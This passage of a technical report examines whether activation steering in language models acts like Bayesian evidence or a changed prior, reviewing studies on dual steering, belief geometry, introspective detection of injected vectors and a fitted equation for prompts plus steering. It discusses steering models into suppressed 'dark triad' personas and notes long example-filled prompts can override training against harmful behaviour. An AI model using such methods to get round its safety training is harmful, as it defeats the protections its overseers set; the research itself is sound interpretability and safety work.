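The log-odds of "mother" against "father" rise by exactly 4 nats at each step. The probability of "friend" rises by 24 percentage points and then falls by 37, even though its logit never changes. Park and colleagues call this leakage. In their view, "friend" would ideally stay at 40% throughout, and "mother" would gain only what "father" lost.

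Whether leakage is a fault depends on what steering is supposed to do. Someone who received real evidence that was e² times as likely if the word was "mother" as if it was "friend", and e² times as likely if it was "friend" as if it was "father", should move from the first row of the table to the second. They would be right to consider "friend" more likely than before, because they had nearly ruled out "father". Park and colleagues' ideal is instead what the speaker would have said if the person referred to had been female. By this report's reading, leakage is therefore a problem for controlling a model but not an objection to the evidence account.

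Their remedy, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the dual coordinates instead of the activation:

φ(steered h) = φ(h) + t × (probe vector)

They prove that the dual steering path passes through the activation that gives the probe a chosen reading while changing the model's prediction the least, provided that such a minimum exists. The change is measured by D(p‖q), where p is the unsteered prediction and q is the steered one.

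With one more assumption, it also changes everything unrelated to the concept as little as possible. Words must come in pairs such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", the concept must split every pair in the same ratio, and neutral words such as "friend" must not depend on it. The divergence then has two parts:

D(p‖q) = (probability of all paired words before steering) × (divergence in the concept) + (divergence in everything else)

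If the probe reading fully determines the concept's probability, choosing a reading fixes the first part, so minimizing the total minimizes the second part. The straight-line path minimizes the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), under a corresponding constraint. In this divergence, the first part is multiplied by the probability of the paired words after steering, so moving probability to neutral words reduces the divergence. Park and colleagues offer this as the explanation for leakage.

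A step in the dual coordinates can lead to a point that no activation corresponds to, because a weighted average of the output vectors can't lie outside the region they span. The algorithm therefore takes many small steps in the activation itself. At each step, it computes the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current probabilities and solves for the change in activation that would move φ along the probe vector. When the model is almost certain of its next word, this covariance is close to zero in most directions, so the algorithm adds a small constant that first moves the model toward less certain predictions.

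For the Gemma-3-4B tests, Park and colleagues drew contexts from 10,000 passages of web text and built more than 300 word pairs for changes such as present to past tense or English to French. They steered until the target words had 99.99% of the pairs' combined probability. As they steered, they measured how much probability stayed on the paired words, how far the distribution over all other words diverged from its starting point, and how much the ranking of those other words changed.

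Both methods reached the target. Dual steering did better on all three measures when steering Gemma from English to French, and when steering MetaCLIP-2 from yellow to green objects and from carrots to broccoli. In one MetaCLIP-2 example, the caption "a photo of one cat" was steered toward dogs. Ordinary steering temporarily made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result, while dual steering moved probability from cats to dogs and from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

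Addition came much closer to dual steering when Park and colleagues added a difference of mean activations, the kind of vector most steering papers use. The paired words often kept their combined probability and the off-target divergence stayed low for several concepts, though the rankings could still shift. The theorem's assumption about probes also fails to some extent, because dual-steered activations typically gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe reading did. Dual steering still outperformed addition in these tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

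### What hidden layers store

All of this applies to the output, where logits are linear in the activation. If a hidden layer stored the log-probabilities of concepts in the same way, averaging two of its activations would pool the beliefs log-linearly. But a layer could instead store the probabilities themselves. Averaging would then produce a linear pool, and a steering vector would add a fixed number of percentage points to a concept's probability rather than a fixed number of nats to its log-probability.

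*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives evidence that transformers store probabilities. It reports experiments on small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. For one process, Mess3, which has three hidden states, an ideal observer of the sequence would assign a probability to each state. Because the three probabilities sum to one, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over all possible sequences, these points form a fractal. The paper finds a linear projection of the final residual stream that closely reproduces this fractal, and the match improves as the model's prediction error falls.

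If a projection of the activations gives the model's probabilities exactly, then averaging activations at 0.1% and 50% gives about 25%, as in the linear pool. Larger steps can push the result out of range. For example, adding the difference between an 80% and a 20% activation to a 50% activation gives 110%, which isn't a valid probability. The later layers haven't learned to handle such an activation.

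Testing whether a model stores log-odds or probabilities requires extreme probabilities. Between 20% and 80%, the relationship between the two is nearly linear, so a linear probe that reads one well will usually read the other well too. In that range, adding 1.39 nats to the log-odds moves 20% to 50% and 50% to 80%, and so does adding 30 percentage points to the probability. Starting from 1%, however, adding 1.39 nats gives 3.9%, while adding 30 points gives 31%.

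The same activation can also contain both probabilities and log-probabilities. The final residual stream in these small transformers must hold the log-probabilities of the next token in nearly linear form, since the model computes its logits from it. Suppose each hidden state always produced its own token, so that the belief in a state equaled the probability of its token. Averaging the 0.1% and 50% activations would then give 25% on the belief projection but, ignoring normalization, about 2% for the token. In activations the model produces without steering, the two values would always match. Those activations would therefore have to lie on a curved surface, and the average would lie outside it.

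In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved surfaces of this sort in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined its prediction for the next number. Llama's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so one set of next-token probabilities gives the full predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the one that had generated the list.

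As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average activations traced a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate the further it was moved along the curve, so no single direction represented "a higher mean" over the whole range. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families.

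Sarfati and colleagues then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. They subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference to activations for 300. This experiment is an unusually clean test of the pooling account, although they don't make that comparison themselves.

Write N(300, 100) for a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. An equal log-linear pool of N(300, 100) and N(700, 100) has a log-density of

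−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) + constant

which is exactly N(500, 100). A linear pool of the two also has a mean of 500, but its variance is 100² + 200² = 50,000, which makes its standard deviation about 224, and it has separate humps at 300 and 700. Log-linear steering should therefore have moved the mean without changing the spread.

When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations in a straight line until the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution had a variance they call large, though they give no figure. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the prediction stayed much closer to N(500, 100). Checking only the mean would not have revealed this difference, because both methods moved it to about 500.

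The layer makes it doubtful that the result is linear pooling, even though it looks like it. Sarfati and colleagues plot the curves mainly at layer 14, but they describe the steered activations as coming from the last layer. Last-layer activations pass only through the final normalization before the model computes its logits, so the algebra of the log-linear pool should hold almost exactly there.

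Normalization can't explain the extra width. The midpoint of two vectors is never longer than their average length, so rescaling it to the standard length scales up the pooled logits and narrows the distribution. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the standard deviation would fall from 100 to about 84.

A more likely explanation is that the model's predictions aren't quite normal far from the mean. Under N(300, 100), the number 700 is about 3,000 times less likely than 300. A model that gave 700 a somewhat higher probability would still match the distribution well by most measures, but a log-linear pool is sensitive to such differences. If the predictions instead had the exponential tails of a Laplace distribution, again with a standard deviation of 100, their log-linear pool would be flat from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 174. Steering could therefore produce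 a wide distribution even while pooling log-probabilities perfectly.

Activations between the two averages, including the midpoint, may also be ones that the model normally produces when it doesn't know which distribution applies. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 1,000 numbers from N(300, 100) followed by numbers from N(700, 100). Its predicted mean moved to 700 quickly, but the spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed a single normal distribution had generated all the numbers would respond far more slowly, and after 1,000 numbers of each kind would still expect a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224.

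A researcher could check the tails directly by pooling the model's two predicted distributions, once as probabilities and once as log-probabilities, and comparing each result with the steered prediction. This wouldn't require assuming that any of the distributions are normal. Repeating the comparison with the vector added at a middle layer would test whether hidden layers pool probabilities or log-probabilities, which can't be determined from an experiment at the last layer.

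## Whether the shift counts as evidence, as a changed prior, or as neither

If steering adds a constant to a concept's log-odds, the constant could belong either to the prior log-odds or to the log-likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule adds to them. The evidence account counts it as a log-likelihood ratio, whereas *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* counts it as a change in the prior, on the grounds that a steering vector should change behavior in the same way whatever the prompt is. For example, a vector for happiness should make a model's replies happier even when the prompt is sad.

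### Prior or evidence

A single output can't distinguish these readings. Suppose a model begins with a 10% belief in a persona (log-odds of −2.20 nats), the prompt adds 1 nat of evidence, and steering adds 1.5 nats. The total is 0.30 nats, or a 57% belief, whether steering raised the prior to 33% and left the evidence at 1 nat, or left the prior at 10% and raised the evidence to 2.5 nats.

Even without steering, the line between prior and evidence is partly a matter of convention. I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of the log-likelihood ratio and its history, gives the example of a defendant in court. The initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the jury thinks of the defendant as a random person in the world than if it knows the defendant lives in the town where the crime happened. The jury can treat the address as part of the prior or as the first piece of evidence, and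 should arrive at the same final odds.

Comparing short and long prompts can distinguish the readings. *Belief Dynamics* assumes that in-context examples (worked examples placed in the prompt) have diminishing returns, with the evidence from N examples growing as N raised to a power less than one. If that power were one half, for instance, N examples would supply √N nats. A steering vector that acted like four extra examples would then add 2 nats to an empty prompt but only about 0.25 to a prompt with 60 examples, while a changed prior would add 2 nats to both. The paper's formula adds the full steering term at every prompt length, and it closely predicts the average behavior of several models.

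The shift from a steering vector adds in full to the evidence in the prompt. This counts against treating the vector as more examples of the same kind, but independent evidence from a separate source would also add in full. But the vector may not be independent of the prompt. Researchers often build difference-of-means vectors from prompts much like the ones they later steer, so a model that treated the vector as evidence should discount whatever the two have in common.

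To test whether steering acts as evidence or changes the prior, a researcher could build one vector from the examples in a prompt and another from unrelated examples of the same concept, then scale them to have equal effects on an empty prompt. If steering acts as evidence, the first vector should shift the log-odds less on the original prompt, because it repeats examples already there. If steering changes the prior, both vectors should shift the log-odds equally.

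A theorem that Good credits to Alan Turing is a problem for the evidence reading. The theorem is that the expected likelihood ratio in favor of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Good illustrates it with a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, and any other result is four-fifths as likely. If the die is fair, the average ratio in favor of "loaded" is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. So an experiment that can produce evidence for a wrong hypothesis must sometimes produce evidence against it too.

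Steering with a fixed coefficient changes the odds by the same factor whether or not the concept is true. A shift of 1.5 nats always multiplies them by about 4.5. Good doesn't discuss steering, but this report infers from his dice example that it resembles reporting a six after every throw. Each report has the form of real evidence, but neither the fair die nor the loaded one would keep producing sixes.

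A changed prior has to match how common the concept is, but it doesn't have to satisfy Turing's theorem. Suppose weddings are the subject of 2% of a model's training documents but half of the documents a wedding planner gives it. Adding 3.89 nats to the log-odds for every document is then the right correction, provided that wedding documents and other documents each look the same in both settings. On ordinary documents, the same shift would make the model far too confident that a document concerns weddings.

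### Supplying a ratio or fixing a probability

Steering doesn't give the model an observation that anyone could put into words, but two established methods of updating don't require one. Virtual evidence, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, requires only a likelihood ratio, while Jeffrey conditioning, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, requires a new probability. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) compares the two and traces Jeffrey conditioning to Jeffrey's example of an observation by candlelight.

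Suppose someone glimpses a letter by candlelight and gets the impression that it came from a lawyer. Using virtual evidence, they judge that the impression is four times as likely if it did, and multiply their odds by four. Using Jeffrey's rule, they decide that the probability is now 50%, wherever it started, and then recalculate everything that depends on it:

q(A) = Σ q(E_i) × p(A | E_i)

Here p is the belief before the glimpse, q is the belief after it, and the E_i are the possibilities whose probabilities the glimpse directly changes. The rule assumes that the glimpse does not change any p(A | E_i). If 70% of lawyers' letters and 10% of other letters threaten legal action, the probability of a threat rises from 22% to 40%.

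By this report's analogy, adding a vector corresponds to virtual evidence, and clamping corresponds to Jeffrey's rule. To clamp a concept, a researcher moves the activation along the concept's direction until a probe gives a chosen reading. The size of the move then depends on the prompt:

| Belief before | After adding 1.39 nats | After clamping to 80% | Nats added by the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
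| 20% | 50% | 80% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 80% | 0 |

Munk and colleagues note that Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule can each reproduce the other's result with suitably chosen numbers, as in the middle row. The difference appears only when results from several starting points are compared. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting beliefs and Pearl's is for improving them. A clamp acts as a correction because it discards whatever the prompt implied about the concept, while an added vector keeps the prompt's contribution in the total.

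Virtual evidence gives the same result in any order, but Jeffrey's rule may not. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, works through a set of numbers from Jeffrey that could describe a model's beliefs about a text:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10% | 20% |
| Informal | 40% | 30% |

Setting "formal" to 50% lowers "angry" from 50% to 45.2%. Setting "angry" back to 50% then lowers "formal" to 48.9%. In the opposite order, setting "angry" to 50% changes nothing, and setting "formal" to 50% then lowers "angry" to 45.2%. The result of clamping two overlapping directions should also depend on the order, because the later clamp disturbs the earlier one. Adding two vectors at the same layer gives the same sum in either order.

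Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask whether successive revisions should commute, that is, give the same result in either order. Wagner answers that they should if each revision represents the same new learning in both orders, but that a new probability is the wrong way to represent new learning. A new probability reflects all of a person's evidence, old and new, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s. The ratio of new odds to old odds represents the new evidence alone, and revisions that keep these ratios the same in both orders do commute.

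In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule using such ratios and gave them a physical interpretation, in which a given stimulus multiplies the odds by a fixed factor whatever the person believed before. This comes close to describing a steering vector. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to the same stimulus would then drive the probability toward 1, but looking at the same letter repeatedly in the same light shouldn't make anyone certain that a lawyer wrote it.

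Wagner argues that Field's mathematics holds without the physical interpretation. But the evidence account of steering needs that interpretation, because it proposes that steering has a fixed effect. It predicts that doubling the coefficient will double the shift, even though the model has learned nothing new. Garber's objection is therefore a good reason to think that models shouldn't respond to steering this way, but it doesn't refute the account as a description of what they do.

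### Correct arithmetic and unwarranted conclusions

Evidence must be correlated with the truth, but a researcher can choose a steering vector without regard to the truth. If a researcher adds a "the user is French" vector to every prompt, the vector is equally likely to be present whether or not the user is French. It therefore provides ln(1), or zero, nats of evidence, even though it may shift the model's log-odds that the user is French by 3 nats.

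A vector could become evidence if something outside the model made its use depend on the facts. Suppose a company adds the vector for 90% of its French users and 10% of the others. The vector is then nine times as likely to be present if the user is French, which amounts to 2.20 nats of evidence. If the vector's presence were independent of the prompt's evidence, a coefficient that shifted the log-odds by 2.20 nats would give the model a warranted belief.

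Defenders of the evidence account can reply that it describes the form of the update, not its justification. Someone who trusts a forged letter can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion. This is a fair defense of the claim that steering adds to log-odds, but it requires giving up another result that Good attributes to Turing, that the expected weight of evidence in favor of the truth is never negative. Real evidence moves beliefs toward the truth on average, and an arbitrarily chosen vector has no such tendency. This matters little when a researcher steers tone or persona, where there may be no fact for the model to get wrong, but it is a serious problem when a researcher steers factual answers.

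### Whether models notice an injected vector

Someone who learns that a letter is forged should subtract whatever its wording added to their log-odds. Likewise, a model that reasoned well about evidence should subtract the effect of a steering vector if it recognized that the vector was planted. Whether models can recognize planted vectors is therefore relevant to whether the shift counts as evidence.

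*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can detect a concept injected into their activations. Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject a thought, added a vector for one of 50 randomly selected words, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

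Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting them before unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The share of yes answers didn't rise. Random vectors were harder for the model to detect than concept vectors. Even when they were much larger, it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

A vector can also affect the output without the model detecting it. In one trial with a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting an injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Because the detection rate is only 20%, a denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection, a trial in which the model reports nothing still has a 44% chance of containing one.

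*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to training done after a model has learned to predict text. Before that training, Google's Gemma3-27B reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. The finished model detected 10.8% of injections at a coefficient of 2, with no false positives. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false positives to 7.3%. They attribute this to models learning to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what the models can detect.

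The paper also finds a mechanism in which some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress later features that produce a "no" by default. The paper calls the earlier features "evidence carriers", but they carry evidence that something has disturbed the activations, which is separate from evidence for the injected concept.

Smaller models may not be able to detect injected vectors at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much vectors raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" in Llama-3.1-8B, across eight layers and five strengths. The rise was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?", with a correlation of 0.999. *Belief Dynamics* ran its main experiments on the instruction-tuned version of this model. If that version can't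 detect vectors either, we can't learn from the steady shifts in those experiments whether a model that noticed the vector would discount it.

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a small, 7-billion-parameter model on brief injections, raising its detection accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. But a model also needs to identify where a disturbance came from, because a concept prompted by the user's text may be good evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish altered text, altered activations and no intervention, and reports that models that couldn't detect whether an intervention had occurred also failed this harder test.

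A model could also detect a vector without discounting it. To test this, a researcher could compare how far the same vector and coefficient move a concept's log-odds on trials where the model reports the injection and on trials where it doesn't. If the model discounts what it detects, the shift should be smaller on trials with a report.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can treat an injected vector as if it were their own activity. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and when asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Normally, bread-related activity just before the word would be good evidence that the model had meant to say it. The injection broke that connection, but the model answered as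 if it still held.

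## Predicting the joint effect of prompts and steering

If steering adds a fixed number of nats to a concept's log-odds, and examples in the prompt also add nats, a researcher should be able to swap one for the other at a predictable rate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports the most direct test of the evidence account so far, an experiment that varied steering and prompt examples together.

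### The equation

They model the log-odds of a concept after N in-context examples, with a steering coefficient of m, as

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The constant b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is strongly negative for a persona that the model's training suppresses. The constant a is the number of nats that each unit of the coefficient adds. In the last term, γ is the evidence from the first example, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. (Some of the paper's equations carry minus signs that would make each example lower the probability. Here, positive terms always favor the concept.)

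The last term starts from the assumption that a concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every example that contradicts it. All N examples in these prompts show the persona's answer, so they all contradict the opposite persona and none contradict the persona itself. This would make the evidence grow in proportion to N. But earlier work found that a model's error on the nth example falls as a power law, roughly A/n^α above some floor. Adding up these errors over N examples gives about A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), which Bigelow and colleagues use as the evidence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) introduced this step to convert steps of ordinary training into the number of updates an ideal Bayesian learner would need.

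*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to models that learn the structure of a graph from examples. It gives a more intuitive reason for the discount, which is that the observations are correlated. For example, ten answers from one persona aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples supply √N nats. The equation then gives these probabilities for the persona's answer:

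| Examples | Evidence (nats) | No steering | One nat of steering | Two nats of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 8 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The model switches to the persona where the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In this case the switch comes at 16 examples without steering, at 9 with one nat of steering and at 4 with two. The first nat replaces seven examples and the second only five, because later examples add less evidence. For a persona with b = −8, the first nat would replace 15 examples, moving the switch from 64 to 49.

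Near the switching point, a small change in either the prompt or the coefficient produces a large change in behavior. Bigelow and colleagues consider this important for safety. Long prompts full of examples can override a model's training against harmful behavior, and the equation gives a way to predict how long such a prompt must be.

The derivation assumes that the model's error falls as a power law, but the finished equation implies a much faster fall, and the paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. With the same numbers, a power law with α = 0.5 would halve the error between 64 and 256 examples, while the equation reduces it from 0.018 nats to about 0.000006. It is therefore better to treat the exponent as a description of the data than as a consequence of the theory.

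### The experiment

The main tests used five personas, three based on the "dark triad" traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two on forms of nihilism. For each persona, the researchers asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model agree more often wouldn't have raised the score.

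A pilot run identified the layer at which steering had the most effect, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the main experiment steered only there. It covered 33 coefficients from −10 to 10 and 25 prompt lengths. For each combination, the researchers sampled 100 prompts and averaged the results. They then fitted the equation's four parameters to 725 of these averages, from 29 of the coefficients. (At the largest coefficients, behavior collapsed toward chance.)

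To check the predictions on data the fit hadn't used, they applied 10-fold cross-validation. They set aside about three neighboring coefficients at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing results. The table shows the correlations between predicted and measured values:

| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for switching points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
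| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 | not given |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

The larger Llama model took up a persona after only a few examples, but the same equation described its behavior. Traits with high starting probabilities, including interests in science and music, had a lower correlation, perhaps partly because there was a smaller range of probabilities to predict. In the last test, the model had to learn a scrambled mapping between financial sentences and the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". This task took many more examples and had three possible answers instead of two, but the equation fit nearly as well as it did for the personas.

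### How much the correlations establish

An equation with four parameters that predicts hundreds of averages this closely is a useful summary of how these models behave. It's less clear that the results confirm straight lines in log-odds, which the evidence account depends on. Many S-shaped curves look almost identical when plotted as probabilities. For example, a curve based on the normal distribution can stay within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere, but it isn't straight in log-odds. Where the logistic curve reaches 5.1 nats, the normal one is at 6.6. A correlation of 0.98 between probabilities isn't enough to distinguish the two curves.

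The design also makes high correlations fairly easy to get. With long prompts, the persona's answer was close to certain at almost every coefficient, so an equation could do well just by putting the boundary between "rarely" and "nearly always" in the right place. Bigelow and colleagues gave these plateaus less weight when fitting the parameters. This helps the fit but doesn't make the correlation a stricter measure. Most of the held-out coefficients also lay between coefficients used in the fit, so the test mainly measured interpolation. The correlation for switching points is more informative because it concerns the region where behavior changes.

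Averaging causes a different problem, because the fitted value of a can be much smaller than the shift on any individual prompt. Suppose half of the prompts start at log-odds of −3 nats and the other half at +3, for an average probability of 50%. Adding 1 nat to every prompt gives probabilities of 12% and 98%, which average 55%, only 0.2 nats above the starting point. A constant shift can also appear to vary with prompt length if the prompts' starting log-odds are more spread out at some lengths than at others. And a smooth average can hide prompts that don't follow the equation at all. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than raw data.

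Steering also failed in some models, such as phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model on which it had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that such models may represent beliefs nonlinearly, that the method for making vectors may not suit these models, or that the models may have no distinct representation of the persona to steer. Any of these could be true, but if every failure can be explained by a poor vector, no failure is evidence against the account. Testing the account would require a way to tell a good vector from a bad one before steering with it.

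Vectors built from prompts that already contained examples were longer than those built from a single question, but they had less effect when the researchers rescaled both to equal length. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect examples to help a vector capture the persona better. One possible explanation is that examples add other differences to the activations, so that less of the vector's length points toward the persona.

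Even if the effects of prompts and steering added perfectly, the two could still work by different mechanisms. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't reproduce the effects of prompts on a model's activations. Steering came closer to reproducing them, and worked better, when the steering coefficient could vary from token to token.

### Whether models treat prompts as evidence

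The equation's last term assumes that models learn from examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers can check this without steering, using tasks where they know the right answer. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) did so with coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Before seeing any flips, every model they tested favored heads. Telling models without instruction tuning that the coin was biased made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

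Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating with forgetting, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor below one. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which Bigelow and colleagues steered. After ten more flips, a flip would keep 28% of its weight in the first model and about 0.05% in the second. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, but with a factor of 0.47, the whole sequence of flips has only about as much weight as two new flips.

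Most statements, unlike coin flips, have no known right answer against which to check a model's update. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) therefore checked models' updates against the models' own probabilities. In one example, a speaker whose favorite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare mentions a liking for "social observers". The researchers measured how probable a model found this remark from a fan of each author, which gives the model's own log-likelihood ratio. They compared this ratio with how far the remark moved the model's log-odds between the two authors.

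Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between required and actual updates ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the ten models Imran and colleagues tabulated, and it rose with model size. The slopes were only 0.30 to 0.48. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had a correlation of 0.74 and a slope of 0.46, a remark that should have moved the log-odds by 2 nats, according to the model's own likelihoods, moved them by about 0.9. About a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues suspect that the slopes are low partly because their remarks were improbable sentences, and noise in the estimated likelihood ratios would also lower them. Their models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Even so, the results illustrate that updates can correlate fairly well with the required ones and still be about half the right size.

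Models don't always update too little, though. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven models one coin flip per turn of a conversation. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. The form of the evidence also affects how much models update. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) measured how many new flips it took to outweigh 64 old ones. An ideal observer would need the same number whether the prompt listed the old flips or only gave their totals. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 flips counted as 20 to 53 when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized, and larger models came no closer to 64.

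The equation of Bigelow and colleagues can closely fit a model that is bad at Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied Gemma-2-9B on a task in which an assistant learns a traveler's preferences from earlier choices and recommends one of three flights. The model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant hardly more often than chance. After fine-tuning on that assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time. Yet the persona equation described a model of the same name and size with a correlation of 0.97.

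Models weigh evidence more accurately when they write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify, along with all the probabilities they needed. Models that answered without reasoning strayed far from the correct answers after only a few experiments, while recent models that reasoned first came very close to the exact answer. Li and colleagues found that 64 flips counted as 58 to 67 in either form once a model had written down the counts. The persona experiments measured immediate yes-or-no answers, so their equation describes models that don't reason first. A model that calculates its answer from written counts might respond quite differently to an added vector.

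The equation also requires a prompt made of interchangeable examples, because it measures evidence only by their number, N. *Stories in Space*, which used ordinary stories, found belief updates hard to model directly because the evidence varied so much from text to text. Sentences in a story can range from irrelevant to decisive as evidence of a character's happiness.

### A sharper test

One improvement would be to estimate b, γ and α from unsteered prompts and a from steering without examples, then predict every combination without further fitting. In the case tabulated above, nine examples alone raise the probability from 1.8% to 26.9%, and one nat of steering alone raises it to 4.7%. Together they should give 50% if their effects add in log-odds, or about 30% if they add in probability. Testing each prompt separately would avoid the problems with averages, and comparing log-odds instead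 of probabilities would expose errors near 0% and 100%.

Mixed evidence would also test the example term. Suppose a prompt contains eight answers that fit a persona and eight that contradict it. The equation's likelihood depends only on how many answers fit and how many don't, so the two groups should cancel in either order. If models give earlier examples less weight, as they did with coin flips, the last eight answers should outweigh the first eight.

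A third possibility is to steer a model and then show it new evidence. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a fair coin, but the next few tosses should change the first estimate much more than the second. How much new evidence changes a belief therefore indicates how much evidence the belief is equivalent to, which can't be read from its current probability. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models a record of 16 flips and, only at the record's last few token positions, adding a vector made from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved the prediction about as far as a real difference between such records would. After 16 new flips, at most 12% of the injected difference remained, compared with 42% of a real one.

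The new flips themselves seem to have removed the injected difference, because a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. The larger Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept between 34% and 61% of the injected difference, more than the 29% it kept of a real one. Most layers in this model carry a running state forward instead of reading from earlier tokens, but Li and colleagues tested only one model with this design, so they couldn't say whether the design was responsible.

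Their other experiment came closer to the persona tests, because it kept the vector in place at every position while the model read the new flips. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift in log-odds stayed constant as flips accumulated, as it should if a·m is fixed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new flips. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the prediction until new flips arrived, and then shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 nats. A fixed a·m can't produce either of the Qwen results.

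The vector also made Qwen3-8B less responsive to evidence. The slope of its predictions against the share of heads in 16 new flips fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Some of that fall would occur even if the vector shifted the log-odds by a constant, since probabilities near 100% have little room to rise. If the new flips alone moved the model between 33% and 67%, adding 2.3 nats to the log-odds would raise those probabilities to 83% and 95%, a slope of about 0.24. Under that assumption, saturation explains most of the drop, but the vector must also have weakened the flips' effect on the log-odds.

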